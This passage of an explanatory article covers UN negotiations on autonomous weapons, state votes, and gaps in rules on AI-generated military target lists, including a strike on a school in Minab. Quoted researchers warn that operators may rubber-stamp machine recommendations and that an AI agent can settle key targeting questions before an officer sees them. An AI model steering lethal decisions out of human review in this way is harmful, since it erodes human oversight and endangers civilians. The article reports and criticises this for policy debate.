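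Most governments want to negotiate. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In October, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China was one of nine states that abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted by TV3, describes China's policy as carefully maintained ambiguity. In Geneva, China welcomed the experts' report and supported developing rules within the convention, but asked only for a mandate everyone could accept.

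The convention works by consensus, so 163 votes could not overrule five. Its review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November with an agreement to continue the work for two more years. Anews reports that countries remain divided over whether the result should be legally binding. The agreement fell short of what the UN and many governments had asked for, and it gives commanders no new duties. The two years might be useful if delegates discuss the disputed limits rather than which of the words "control" and "judgment" comes first.

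### Target lists remain outside

The negotiations in Geneva concern weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Jean-Marc Rickli, a security researcher, told Rabechault and Zamora that this agenda is very narrow, because militaries increasingly use AI to generate targets for people to approve. De Roucy-Rochegonde asked what kind of supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgment instead of automatically approving the machine's recommendations.

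Much of the strike on the school in Minab falls outside these requirements. People formally chose the target, so the American directive classes the Tomahawk missiles as semi-autonomous and doesn't require senior approval for them. The missiles also seem to fall outside the UN description. The directive doesn't cover the software that helped prepare the target list, because that software isn't a weapon. Rules about weapons also don't address Davidovic's concern that an AI agent can settle the important questions before an officer sees the target.

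Some members of Congress want to close part of this gap. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank called this a "big change".

Extending the directive would bring more software under its requirements for testing and human judgment, but its limits on time and area are meant for weapons in flight, and a target can stay on a list for years. A rule for target lists would need to specify how old the evidence may be and who must check again before anyone launches a missile.
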